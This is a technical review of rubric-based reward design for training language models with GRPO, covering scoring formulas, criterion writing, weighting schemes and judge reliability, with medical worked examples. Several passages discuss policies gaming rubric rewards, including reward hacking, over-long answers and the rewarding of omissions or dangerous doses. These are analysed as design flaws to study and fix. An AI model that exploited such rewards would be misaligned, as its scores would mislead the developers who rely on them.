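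Ahmadi and colleagues adjust rewards for differences between prompts, but their algorithm cancels the adjustment. Their "complexity-aware" reward multiplies each score by a bonus that grows with the number of criteria, on the grounds that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting 5 of 5. They argue that this produces larger updates on demanding prompts. But all the answers to a prompt get the same bonus, and the GRPO formula they print cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation of those answers' rewards. Their results fit this reading. On 500 heart-related HealthBench examples, the reward with the bonus reached an accuracy of 0.502, and the hybrid reward, which has no bonus, reached 0.498. The untrained model scored 0.362.

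A failed call to the judge can cause a smaller discrepancy. For a reweighting baseline, *RuACT* (2026) flips the verdicts on negative criteria, as in $M$, and drops any criterion whose verdict is missing. $P$ and $N$ can then differ between answers to the same prompt. If the judge returns no verdict on the −8 criterion for the careful answer, dropping that criterion leaves $H$ at 0.8 but lowers $M$ from 0.875 to 20/24, or 0.83.

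### What an empty answer scores

If no criterion penalizes an omission, an empty answer scores 0 under $H$ and $N/(P+N)$ under $M$, which is 0.375 in the worked example. As with the reworded paracetamol rubric, the extra points make no difference in ordinary GRPO, where the empty answer's advantage is −0.73 under both formulas. Whether training encourages empty answers depends on how the policy's other attempts at the same prompt score.

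The offset can still mislead people reading a training curve. An average $M$ of 0.4 could come from a policy that outputs almost nothing, and the same number means something different on a rubric with fewer penalties. The offset also matters if a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score or multiplies the score by something else.

Fan and Yoon show how to convert one scale into the other. Their judge scores every criterion in the same direction, so a high number always means good conduct, even on penalties. These weighted scores sum to $p + N - n$. They then subtract $N$ and divide by $P$, which produces $H$ and gives the empty answer a score of zero again.

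If the −8 criterion in the worked example penalized leaving something out, the empty answer would score −0.4 under $H$ and 0.125 under $M$.

### Counting one point twice

HealthBench's haemophilia rubric rewards advice to call for help and also penalizes leaving it out, so the same advice counts twice. Rescaling the score doesn't fix this, because the double counting changes how much that advice counts relative to everything else in the rubric.

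The duplication is easiest to see when penalties are reworded as credits. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes instructions for doing this, in which "Fails to X" becomes "X". Applying them to the haemophilia rubric produces two nearly identical criteria, worth 10 points each.

The physician may have wanted the extra emphasis, but automatically written rubrics can count the same content twice by accident. Gunjal and colleagues' medical example concerns a patient with severe acidosis (blood that is too acidic). One criterion gives 4 points for explaining that doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first, to avoid complications from correcting it too fast. A pitfall criterion subtracts 1 point if the answer recommends only the full calculated dose and "does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". An answer that leaves out the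 danger can therefore miss the 4 points and lose 1 more.

### Penalizing the right answer

A negative criterion should describe the error itself. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, gives the example "discusses IRC Section 355" for a case where that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. If the criterion instead describes avoiding the error but still subtracts points, a good answer meets it and loses points.

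Gunjal and colleagues' appendix contains an example of each kind, both weighted −1. The medical pitfall describes an omission, so the negative weight is correct. The science pitfall, on how well boric acid dissolves, reads "The answer must not incorrectly assume" that a constant meant for ionic compounds determines the result. A literal judge marks this criterion as met when an answer avoids the mistake, so that answer loses a point, while an answer that makes the mistake loses nothing.

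GRPO can magnify a one-point deduction from a score out of 24. If 16 answers earn the same credit and half of them make the mistake, dividing by the standard deviation gives the mistaken answers an advantage of −1 and the correct ones +1. A 10-point deduction would have the same effect.

Gunjal and colleagues used avoidance wording in their training runs and gave each pitfall a weight of +0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion. A positive weight is correct for the science example. For the medical example as printed, it would add 0.9 to the score of a response that leaves out the warning, more than the 0.7 that the overlapping criterion about partial correction is worth. Neither sign works for both examples, so anyone reusing the data has to check the wording of each pitfall before choosing its sign. The instructions for the model that wrote the medical rubrics specify pitfalls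 that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and have a weight of −1 or −2. This matches the medical example but not the wording Gunjal and colleagues describe for training.

The mismatch may have affected later work. Ahmadi and colleagues used the medical data to compare their rewards with Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum, which weights pitfalls at +0.9. That baseline reached an accuracy of 0.396, about 0.1 below their rewards. If they kept the original "Does not mention" wording, the baseline rewarded omissions, and some of the gap comes from that rather than from their formulas.

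The paper's illustration of the data format has the opposite problem. For a question about chest pain, it lists "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" with a weight of −2, so avoiding them lowers the score. Under the hybrid reward, an answer that meets the three positive criteria and gives no unsafe instructions would receive 10.5. Adding a dangerous instruction would raise that to 20, including the 5-point bonus for a flawless answer.

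The judge's instructions can determine whether such errors affect the reward. *RubricHub*'s prompt, like HealthBench's, tells the judge to report only whether a negative criterion is met, so a misworded one penalizes good conduct. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, tells the judge to check whether the answer contains the problem and to ignore any good conduct that the criterion mentions. A judge following that instruction might read the chest-pain criterion as its author intended, so the same rubric could train a policy in opposite directions under two reasonable prompts.

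Gunjal and colleagues' two datasets contain about 42,000 pitfalls, too many to read by hand. But each prompt comes with a reference answer, so a developer can first have the judge score that answer and then inspect every negative criterion it meets. The reference answer to the boric acid question is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." It makes no assumption about ionic compounds, so a literal judge would mark the misworded pitfall as met, and inspecting it would reveal the error. The reference answer to the acidosis question warns about rapid correction, so the judge would not mark the correctly worded pitfall as met.

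## How are criteria written for each prompt?

Physicians spent 11 months on HealthBench, as Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues note in *Health-SCORE* (2026). A training set can need rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts, so developers usually have a language model write them. Their methods differ mainly in what they give the model to work from, which may be an expert's answer, search results, physicians' earlier criteria or the policy's own attempts.

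### From a reference answer to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues gave the writing model each question together with a *reference answer*, a good response that an expert or a stronger model had already produced. The instructions ask for 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. Every criterion gets a label and a weight:

- Essential (5 points): a critical fact or safety check
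- Important (3 or 4 points): key reasoning or completeness
- Optional (1 or 2 points): helpful style or extra depth
- Pitfall (−1 or −2 points): a common mistake or omission

GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the science ones.

In the acidosis case, the patient is a man of 65 kg, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then says that doctors usually correct only part of the deficit at first, and recommends about 150 mEq. GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria:

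- +5: applies the formula
- +5: recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours
- +4: explains that a partial correction avoids the complications of a rapid one
- +3: shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before giving the reduced dose
- +3: uses the patient's weight and blood readings accurately
- +2: says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis
- −1: doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection, if the answer recommends only the full amount

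Nearly everything here comes from the reference answer, including its unexplained step from the calculated 780 mEq to a dose of 150 mEq. Some textbooks suggest giving half the calculated amount at first, which would be 390 mEq, and an answer that followed them would not earn the 5 points for the dose.

The list also splits one calculation into several criteria. Suppose one answer gives only "about 150 mEq over four hours", while another applies the formula, restates the patient's readings and recommends all 780 mEq with no warning. The short, correct answer earns 5 points. The other earns 5 for the formula and 3 for the readings and loses 1 for the pitfall, so it scores 7 despite recommending five times the reference dose. Under the instructions, an answer that misses an Essential criterion is invalid, but in a weighted sum it just doesn't get that criterion's 5 points. A judge that read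 the whole list and gave one overall mark might rank the two answers correctly.

### What the reference answer adds

To compare sources of criteria, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and set aside 1,000 others for testing. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer from 1 to 10, using the whole rubric in some runs and no rubric in the others. The table shows the trained models' HealthBench scores.

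| What the judge used in training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model writing the rubric had access to the reference answer. Physician-written rubrics produced a score of 34.8%, and fine-tuning directly on expert answers produced 20.4%.

Compared with the unaided judge, a reference answer adds 7.8 points, a rubric adds 8.1, and the two together add 12.0. Much of the rubric's benefit therefore overlaps with the reference answer's, but breaking the reference into criteria still adds about 4 points to the gain from the reference alone.

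Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, against 31.7% for marking against the reference answer. They say the rubric method significantly outperforms, but they give no margin of error, so it looks like a tie. Scores also depend on which model writes the rubrics. When six models wrote them without reference answers, the trained policies scored between 31.1% (Qwen-32B's rubrics) and 34.2% (GPT-4o's).

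The best synthetic rubrics nearly tied with physicians' rubrics, which is more impressive because physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test. The near-tie probably depends on the reference answers, though. When Rezaei and colleagues had o3-mini write rubrics from the prompts alone, those rubrics led to lower scores on held-out human rubrics than human-written ones did, 58.8 against 61.0 for general prompts and 37.1 against 39.2 for expert science.

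On their larger medical and science datasets, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method achieved relative gains over scoring without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, so the smaller gain is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to satisfy a rubric judge.

### Why one list for every prompt did worse

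Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria: the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful. The fixed list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, and they attribute this to the requirements and failure modes it missed.

The acidosis case suggests that specific criteria also help by giving the judge facts it may lack. To apply "contains correct information", the judge would need to supply the right dose itself. "Recommends about 150 mEq" states the dose, so the judge only has to look for it in the answer. General criteria also tend to get the same verdict for every answer in a GRPO group, and when they do, they have no effect on the update.

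*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of writing criteria to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. The model averaged 54.7 across four benchmarks before further training and 54.8 after 500 steps with one general scoring prompt. Question-specific criteria that a model wrote from memory raised the average to 55.6, and criteria that a model wrote after searching the web raised it to 56.7. Of the criteria written from memory, 22% named specific content that an answer should include, compared with 56% of those written after a search.

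### Longer and harder rubrics

*RubricHub* contains rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Its pipeline has three stages:

1. A model drafts criteria from the prompt and a sample response, following principles such as testing one thing per criterion. The sample keeps the criteria close to what answers actually contain.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write separate drafts. Another step merges them, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts, so that one model's blind spots matter less.
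3. A model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles a particular edge case efficiently.

The principles recommend at most 25 criteria, but the medical and writing rubrics average more than 30, presumably because the later stages keep adding.

Rewriting Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics in this way, with the same medical questions, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. This is strong evidence that the way rubrics are written matters, but much of the 14-point gain could come from using a stronger model to write them, rather than from the three stages. On *RubricHub*'s own medical questions, asking GPT-5.1 for a rubric without these stages led to a score of 60.9, and adding the stages one at a time raised it to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2. The comparison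 is rough because the two experiments used different questions.

### Reusing experts' criteria

Yang and colleagues reused criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as turning a patient's details into a clinical note. They used software to group criteria with similar meanings. For example, one criterion might require a note to preserve the patient's details, while another forbids invented laboratory results. Both become a general rule against making up clinical information. Experts then revised the groups, leaving 29 reusable criteria.

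For each new prompt, a language model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-rated ones, about 11 on average. Each positive criterion that the response satisfies scores +1, each negative criterion that applies scores −1, and the reward is the average of these scores.

The selection step is essential because some criteria don't fit every prompt. One of the 29, "The answer should provide a combination therapy", was presumably right for the condition it came from but would be wrong for a sprained ankle. Qwen3-8B scored 0.051 on the health-data tasks when all 29 criteria were applied to every prompt, compared with 0.345 when the model selected criteria for each prompt.

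That 0.345 also beat the 0.321 from rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt without a reference answer. Generic lists did poorly elsewhere, but these tasks are unusual. When the job is to reorganize a patient's record, most of the correct content is already in the prompt, and "don't invent anything" is a demanding and checkable rule. That rule would help much less with the bicarbonate dose. The gap is small for a dataset of only 477 conversations. Yang and colleagues also put the criteria in the policy's prompt as well as in its reward, so some of the gain may come from following visible instructions.

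*Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on a medical model, trained a separate model to write rubrics. A language model drafted criteria for each case. Clinicians then chose the ones that fitted and gave them weights from −10 to 10, and language models expanded these examples into a larger training set. The trained model can write a new rubric partway through a conversation with a simulated patient, when no reference answer exists.

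On 100 cases, the generator's criteria agreed with clinicians' choices 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the agreement and counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same dimension, so two criteria about diagnostic accuracy could agree while naming different diagnoses. The figure therefore shows that the generator covers the right topics but doesn't establish that its medical content is correct.

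The generator writes both positive and negative criteria, and the developers first used a single prompt to judge both kinds. With that prompt, the judge often assessed whether an answer was good when a negative criterion required it to report whether an error was present. The developers therefore switched to separate prompts, so the judge is asked whether the answer is acceptable under a positive criterion and whether it is unacceptable under a negative one.

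*Baichuan-M2* reports that rubric training made the model try to cover everything in its answers. To counter this, the training added a bonus for shorter answers rather than a new criterion. The bonus is 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length, and an answer gets it only if its group scores well overall and it is not among the group's weakest answers. The model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, behind only GPT-5 at the time, but its training had too many other components to credit the rubrics in particular.

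### Points and errors that nobody listed

Bicarbonate can lower a patient's potassium to a dangerous level. An answer to the acidosis question that warned about this would earn no points for the warning, because the reference answer doesn't mention potassium.

Training may teach the model to omit such warnings. Because answers have limited space, including a sentence about potassium can mean leaving out one that restates the patient's readings, which is worth 3 points. *RubricHub*'s third stage helps somewhat because it can turn an unexpected strength into a criterion, but only if a sampled answer already contains that strength.

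Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical bound on how far missing criteria can distort training. They assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. If $g_U$ is the update direction under the complete list and $g_R$ is the direction under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

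The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The sum adds up the sizes of the missing weights, so leaving out a 10-point penalty loosens the bound as much as leaving out 10 points of credit. The formula gives only an upper limit, and adding criteria tightens it only if they belong on the complete list. A mistaken criterion introduces an error that the formula doesn't cover.

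Penalties are harder to write than credits because a model can extract the required facts from a reference answer sentence by sentence, but it has to come up with the errors itself, since the answer doesn't contain them. Gunjal and colleagues' datasets contain only about one penalty, or "pitfall", per question, and pitfalls that use the prescribed opening "Does not mention" often repeat a required point. The researchers suggest that writing good pitfalls takes human intuition about how models fail.

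A human-written rubric from Rezaei and colleagues, by contrast, covers a plan for making a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a molecule with two carbon atoms. Six of its 20 criteria are negative, and their penalties total 35 points, compared with 51 points of available credit. An answer loses 8 points for trying to form a six-membered ring from too few carbon atoms, and 10 for proposing an impossible structure such as 2,2-dimethyl-ethanedial, in which one carbon would need five bonds. A chemist would be unlikely to invent that example unprompted, so it may well come from a model's answer.

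### Revising the rubric during training

*OnlineRubrics*, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, draws new criteria from the policy's answers during training. At each step, the current policy and an earlier version of it, either the original or the one from the previous step, answer the same prompt. For each of eight pairs of answers, o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. A second pass merges duplicates, leaving about eight additions, and the judge then scores the answers against the extended rubric.

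Under its prompt, o3-mini must look for signs of reward hacking but can assign only positive weights. It therefore turns a fault in an answer into a criterion that rewards avoiding the fault. For example, one criterion rewards avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

The additions improved results over training on human-written rubrics alone. On held-out human rubrics, the score rose from 61.0 to about 63 for general prompts and from 39.2 to about 41.5 for expert science. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares two answers without a rubric, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 54% or 55%, depending on the comparison model. After a correction for answer length, it rose less, from 28.0% to 31.5% or 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for part of the gain.

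The added criteria might encourage longer answers, as in the glyoxal question. With the original policy as the comparison model, o3-mini added 13 criteria worth 43 points, nearly as much as the chemist's 51 points of credit. One addresses an observed fault, switching languages partway through an answer. Most require more material, including reaction monitoring, purification, costs and scaling up, though another requires the answer to be concise. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tries to discourage unnecessary criteria by testing versions of a rubric on synthetic pairs of answers. But the language model that compares the answers can misjudge content it cannot verify, such as complex code.

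A new criterion can also reward a false statement. Rezaei and colleagues illustrate why rubrics need updating with a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. They present this addition as a desirable point that the rubric misses, but a criterion based on it would train the policy to repeat the mistake. The prompt for o3-mini doesn't include an instruction to check facts.

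Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the documents the policy found to the model that writes the criteria. Each prompt starts with a permanent set of criteria based on a web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 then reads all the answers in the group, their search results and the existing rubric, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found information, and negative ones describe faults. GPT-4.1 is instructed to write negative criteria only for active mistakes, not missing content, and not to write pairs in which one criterion rewards a quality and the other penalizes its absence. This should prevent the kind of double counting found in HealthBench's haemophilia rubric.

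In one experiment, the policy was trained on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some answers unexpectedly included Python code, a known quirk of the Qwen models. An initial rubric was unlikely to cover this, but the model that writes the criteria added a negative criterion for irrelevant code after it appeared. Code then became less common than it was under a fixed rubric. In full training, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued.

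To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues delete any added criterion that gives every answer the same score. They rank the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keep only the top few. This means a penalty is deleted once it succeeds. For example, when no answer contains code any longer, a penalty for code gives every answer the same score and is removed. If code returns, the writing model has to detect it again.

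The ranking also favours common differences over rare errors. In a group of 16 answers with yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion that half of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5. A criterion that penalises a dangerous error found in only one answer has a standard deviation of 0.24, so a criterion about formatting could displace it.

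## How are the weights set, and how much do they matter?

Under GPT-4o's points for the acidosis rubric, an answer recommending five times the reference dose beat a short, correct one by 7 to 5. Changing only the weights can reverse this ranking. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points set by the rubric-writing model with a fixed number for each label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall. With the pitfall reworded as something to avoid, the correct answer scores 1.9, with 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall. The answer with the wrong dose scores 1.7, with 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the patient's readings.

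The pitfall's weight determines which answer ranks first. GPT-4o's weight of −1 made the pitfall count a fifth as much as an Essential criterion, while a weight of 0.9 makes it count nine tenths as much. Any value above 0.7 would put the correct answer first. Gunjal and colleagues chose the four weights by hand, and their ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) don't vary them.

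### Experts, labels and models' own numbers

HealthBench's physicians could use points to mark one omission as far worse than another, but they may not have applied the same standard in every conversation. Labels such as Essential are less precise but more consistent, because every criterion with that label has the same weight on every prompt before scaling. The cheapest option is to show a language model the whole rubric and ask it to set the weights.

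Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, suspected that models are bad at this and tried an easier question. For every pair of criteria, they ask GPT-4.1 which one matters more for the prompt, once in each order. If the two replies agree, the winner should weigh $\alpha$ times as much as the loser, where $\alpha$ is a fixed ratio. Otherwise the two criteria tie. These ratios fill a matrix $A$, and the weights solve

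$$A\,w = \lambda_{\max}\, w, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons fit together perfectly, the weights reproduce every ratio. If they don't, the weights are a compromise. When the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, GPT-4.1 sees its earlier replies and compares all the pairs again.

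One of the paper's examples asks for the capital of France. Suppose the three criteria are that the answer names Paris, has a heading and ends in a friendly way. With equal weights, a plain "Paris" meets one criterion and scores 0.33, while a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly ending meets two and scores 0.67. If GPT-4.1 ranks naming Paris above the two style criteria, the two answers tie when $\alpha$ is 2. When $\alpha$ is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correct answer scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4.

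Yang and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The averages below come from the six reported accuracies.

| How the weights were set | Average accuracy | Change from equal weights, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 gives all the numbers at once | 73.2% | −0.9 to +0.8 |
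| Gunjal and colleagues' labels | 74.5% | +0.1 to +2.6 |
| Less weight for criteria with correlated verdicts | 74.7% | +0.9 to +2.7 |
| Pairwise comparison | 75.7% | +1.3 to +4.2 |

Asking for numbers directly barely helped, and asking for rough labels helped somewhat more. The fourth method ignores importance and only reduces the weight of criteria that tend to get the same verdicts, yet it achieved nearly two thirds of the gain from pairwise comparison. Much of the harm from equal weights may therefore come from counting the same content several times.

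Pairwise comparison had one advantage in this test because, for each benchmark, Yang and colleagues separately chose $\alpha$ and the threshold for repeating the comparisons. But the exact ratio doesn't seem to matter much. On the four benchmarks where they varied it, every value they tried of 2 or more beat the fourth method on average.

The method also needs many calls to the model. A rubric with 30 criteria takes 870 comparisons. At that rate, all of *RubricHub*'s prompts would take about 96 million. A developer only has to make the comparisons once per prompt, however many answers the policy later generates. Yang and colleagues concede that in fields like healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge to judge which criterion matters more.

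They then used the weights to train three small Qwen models with GRPO on prompts from real chats. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. AlpacaEval's judge doesn't see the rubrics, so these win rates measure answer quality better than rubric scores would.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
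| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

For each policy, changing the weights added at least as much as training with equal weights had. This is the best evidence here that static weights can matter.

Other training experiments found smaller effects from simpler methods. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models, once with equal weights and once with weights proposed by GPT-4o. Compared with equal weights, GPT-4o's weights changed the models' average scores over six benchmarks by −0.2, +0.6 and +0.9 points. This fits the weak result in the first table for weights assigned directly as numbers.

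In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using models to act safely. Their rubrics group criteria into four dimensions: the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. They compared fixed weights for these dimensions with weights that a model proposed for each task. Across three models, training with fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, while the difference in tool-use scores ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. The researchers had selected the fixed weights through ablations, so this small advantage may come from tuning.

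Removing a dimension altogether had a much larger effect. Without the criteria on response safety, the safety score fell by 12.0 points, to 72.1. Without the criteria on tool inputs, the safety score rose by 6.2 points, but the tool-use score fell by 3.8. Loye and colleagues don't rely on weights for a few "non-negotiable" criteria. An answer that breaks one of these gets a penalty score for the whole dimension, so it can't make up for the violation by meeting other criteria in that dimension.

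### Letting the judge do the adding

All these methods use what Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula adds them up. They also tried *implicit aggregation*, which shows the judge the whole rubric with its labels and asks for a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall across HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but potentially brittle.

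One reason may be that a judge can apply rules that a sum can't express. It could give the answer recommending 780 mEq a 2 out of 10 because the dose is dangerous, no matter how many smaller criteria the answer meets. But the implicit judge also reads all the criteria together instead of assessing each independently, so the result doesn't show that the fixed weights caused the difference.

Implicit aggregation has drawbacks too. A rating doesn't show which criteria lowered it, so a developer can't correct the balance by changing a weight. And with only ten possible ratings for 16 answers, some answers must tie even if one is clearly better.

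In one ablation, Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, and the policy's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. This 1.6-point gap could easily be chance, since what looks like the same set-up, with labels, scores 35.9% elsewhere in the paper. If these runs used implicit aggregation, as the neighbouring experiments did, removing the labels also didn't make the criteria equal, because the judge could still give more weight to the dose than to restating the patient's readings. The drop to 34.9% when they kept only the Essential criteria is a little more convincing, and suggests that the less important criteria are worth keeping.

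### Weights that move during training

Early in training, a policy may fail nearly every criterion, and later it may fail only the hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore recalculate the weights for every group of answers. Their judge scores each answer on each criterion, and $P_k$ is the group's average score on criterion $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with better answers counting for more. The new weight is

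$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - P_k + \varepsilon)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. They then rescale the weights so that their total stays the same. If two criteria start with equal weights, and the group averages 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, the second ends up with about 25 times the weight of the first.

This beat the better of the two static weightings by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the model. On HealthBench, the largest model's score rose from 55.95 to 57.39. The gain must come from shifting weight among criteria on which the answers still differ, because GRPO already ignores criteria that every answer satisfies equally.

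That shift could be dangerous for rare errors. Suppose an avoidance criterion covers a lethal drug combination, and seven of eight answers avoid it. If $P_k$ is a plain average, it equals 7/8, and the criterion's weight shrinks to 1/64 of its starting value. A criterion about structure that half the answers meet keeps 1/4 of its weight. If the two criteria started with equal weights, the lethal error counts for a sixteenth as much as the point about structure, because the policy rarely makes that error.

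Fan and Yoon let the weights move much less. MetaRubric, their method, sorts criteria into four severity classes with these starting weights:

- nice-to-have: 4
- should-have: 5
- must-have: 6
- contraindication (something the answer must not do): 8

Criteria form a group if they share a severity class and respond in the same way to the changed fact in the prompt's altered copy. After each stage of training, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group's criteria. If $L_g$ is the failure rate for group $g$ and $\bar{L}$ is the average over all groups, then

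$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar{L}), \qquad w = \omega\, e^{\tau_g}$$

where $\omega$ is the class's starting weight and $\tau_g$ starts at zero. Suppose the policy fails 70% of one group of must-haves and the average failure rate is 40%. Then $\tau_g$ rises by 0.03, and the weight goes from 6 to about 6.18.

No weight can rise by more than a fifth or fall by more than a sixth, so contraindications stay between 6.7 and 9.6, and must-haves between 5 and 7.2. These ranges overlap, so another rule keeps the classes in order among criteria that respond to the changed fact in the same way. A policy that has nearly stopped making a dangerous error still loses a lot of credit for repeating it. However, the starting weights are fairly close together. Two nice-to-haves count as much as one contraindication, whereas a physician using HealthBench's scale can give one error ten times the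 penalty of another.

It's unclear how much changing the weights during training helps. When Fan and Yoon froze both the weights and the wording of the criteria, Qwen3-4B's score fell by 3.17 points on HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria, and a related model's fell by 4.40 on questions about dental X-rays. Changing the weights mattered more for the X-rays, and changing the wording more for HealthBench Hard. Each figure comes from a single training run.

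They also trained a new policy from the start with the final rubric. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 13.02 when the rubric changed during training and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Any benefit therefore seems to depend on matching the rubric to the policy's current errors, so other developers could not reuse the final weights and wording as a better rubric.

### A weight counts only if the judge notices the difference

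A developer can give an error a large penalty and still find that it barely affects training, because the judge rarely notices the error. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes this with a quantity called *reward gain*. For criterion $k$, let $\bar{D}_k^{\text{met}}$ be the judge's average score on answers that truly meet it, and $\bar{D}_k^{\text{unmet}}$ the average on answers that don't. The gain is

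$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

and the criterion's effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the share of "yes" verdicts when the right verdict is yes, minus the share when the right verdict is no. A perfect judge has a gain of 1, and a judge that guesses has a gain of 0. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged a dataset with known correct verdicts, its gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Two criteria with the same weight could therefore differ greatly in influence.

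Here is a made-up rubric with one serious penalty and one minor credit:

| Criterion | Weight | "Yes" when true | "Yes" when false | Gain | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | −10 | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Ends with a summary | +3 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | +2.7 |

Suppose one answer is safe but has no summary, while another recommends the dangerous combination and ends with a summary. The correct scores are 0 and −7. With this judge, the safe answer averages 0.05 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.35, and the dangerous one averages 0.95 × 3 − 0.15 × 10 = +1.35. On average, training would favour the dangerous answer by 1.7 points, even though the rubric weights the error more than three times as heavily as the summary.

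Raising the penalty to 100 would bring its effective weight up to the intended 10. But the judge also wrongly flags one safe answer in 20, and each of those answers would then lose 100 points. Most groups of 16 safe answers would include at least one such mistake, and the rest of the rubric would then matter little for that group.

The paper's experiments ran into a similar problem. The researchers used the correct verdicts to rescale the judge's scores so that every criterion had the same gain, then counted how many groups of answers the total score ranked in exactly the right order. With continuous scores, which measure how strongly the judge favours "yes" over "no", rescaling lowered the share of correctly ranked groups. The share fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral-7B's raw scores on the main dataset. The largest drop, from 37.0% to 22.0%, came with a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on prompts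 from *RubricHub*. Dividing by a small gain also enlarges the judge's random errors on that criterion. With yes-or-no verdicts, rescaling changed the share by less than one percentage point.

Limiting extreme scores worked better. The researchers split all the judge's scores for a group into a low and a high cluster, took the median of each, and clipped every score to the range between the two medians. They trained Mistral-7B with GRPO three times for each method. Its average score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores and 52.2 with clipped scores. Clipping keeps one overconfident score from determining a ranking, but it can't reveal errors the judge missed.

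The same paper compares equal, official and learned weights. The dataset's official weights are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. They also define the correct ranking, so with perfect verdicts they would rank every group correctly. With real judges, they did better than equal weights in four of ten comparisons, worse in four and the same in two. With yes-or-no verdicts, the usual kind in rubric training, they raised the share of groups ranked correctly from 30.7% to 32.1% for Mistral-7B and from 56.8% to 58.5% for Qwen3.6-27B.

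The learned weights come from a neural network with only 609 parameters. For each prompt, it takes as input the judge's scores and whether each criterion is hard or soft, then gives each criterion a weight. It was trained on pairs of answers whose correct order was known. It beat equal weights in nine of ten comparisons and lost the other by 0.19 points. The biggest gain was with Qwen3.6-27B's yes-or-no verdicts, where the share reached 62.0%. Because its inputs include the judge's scores, the network can presumably adjust the weights for how the judge handles a criterion as well as how important the criterion is. However, training it requires labelled answers, which most developers of rubric rewards don't have.

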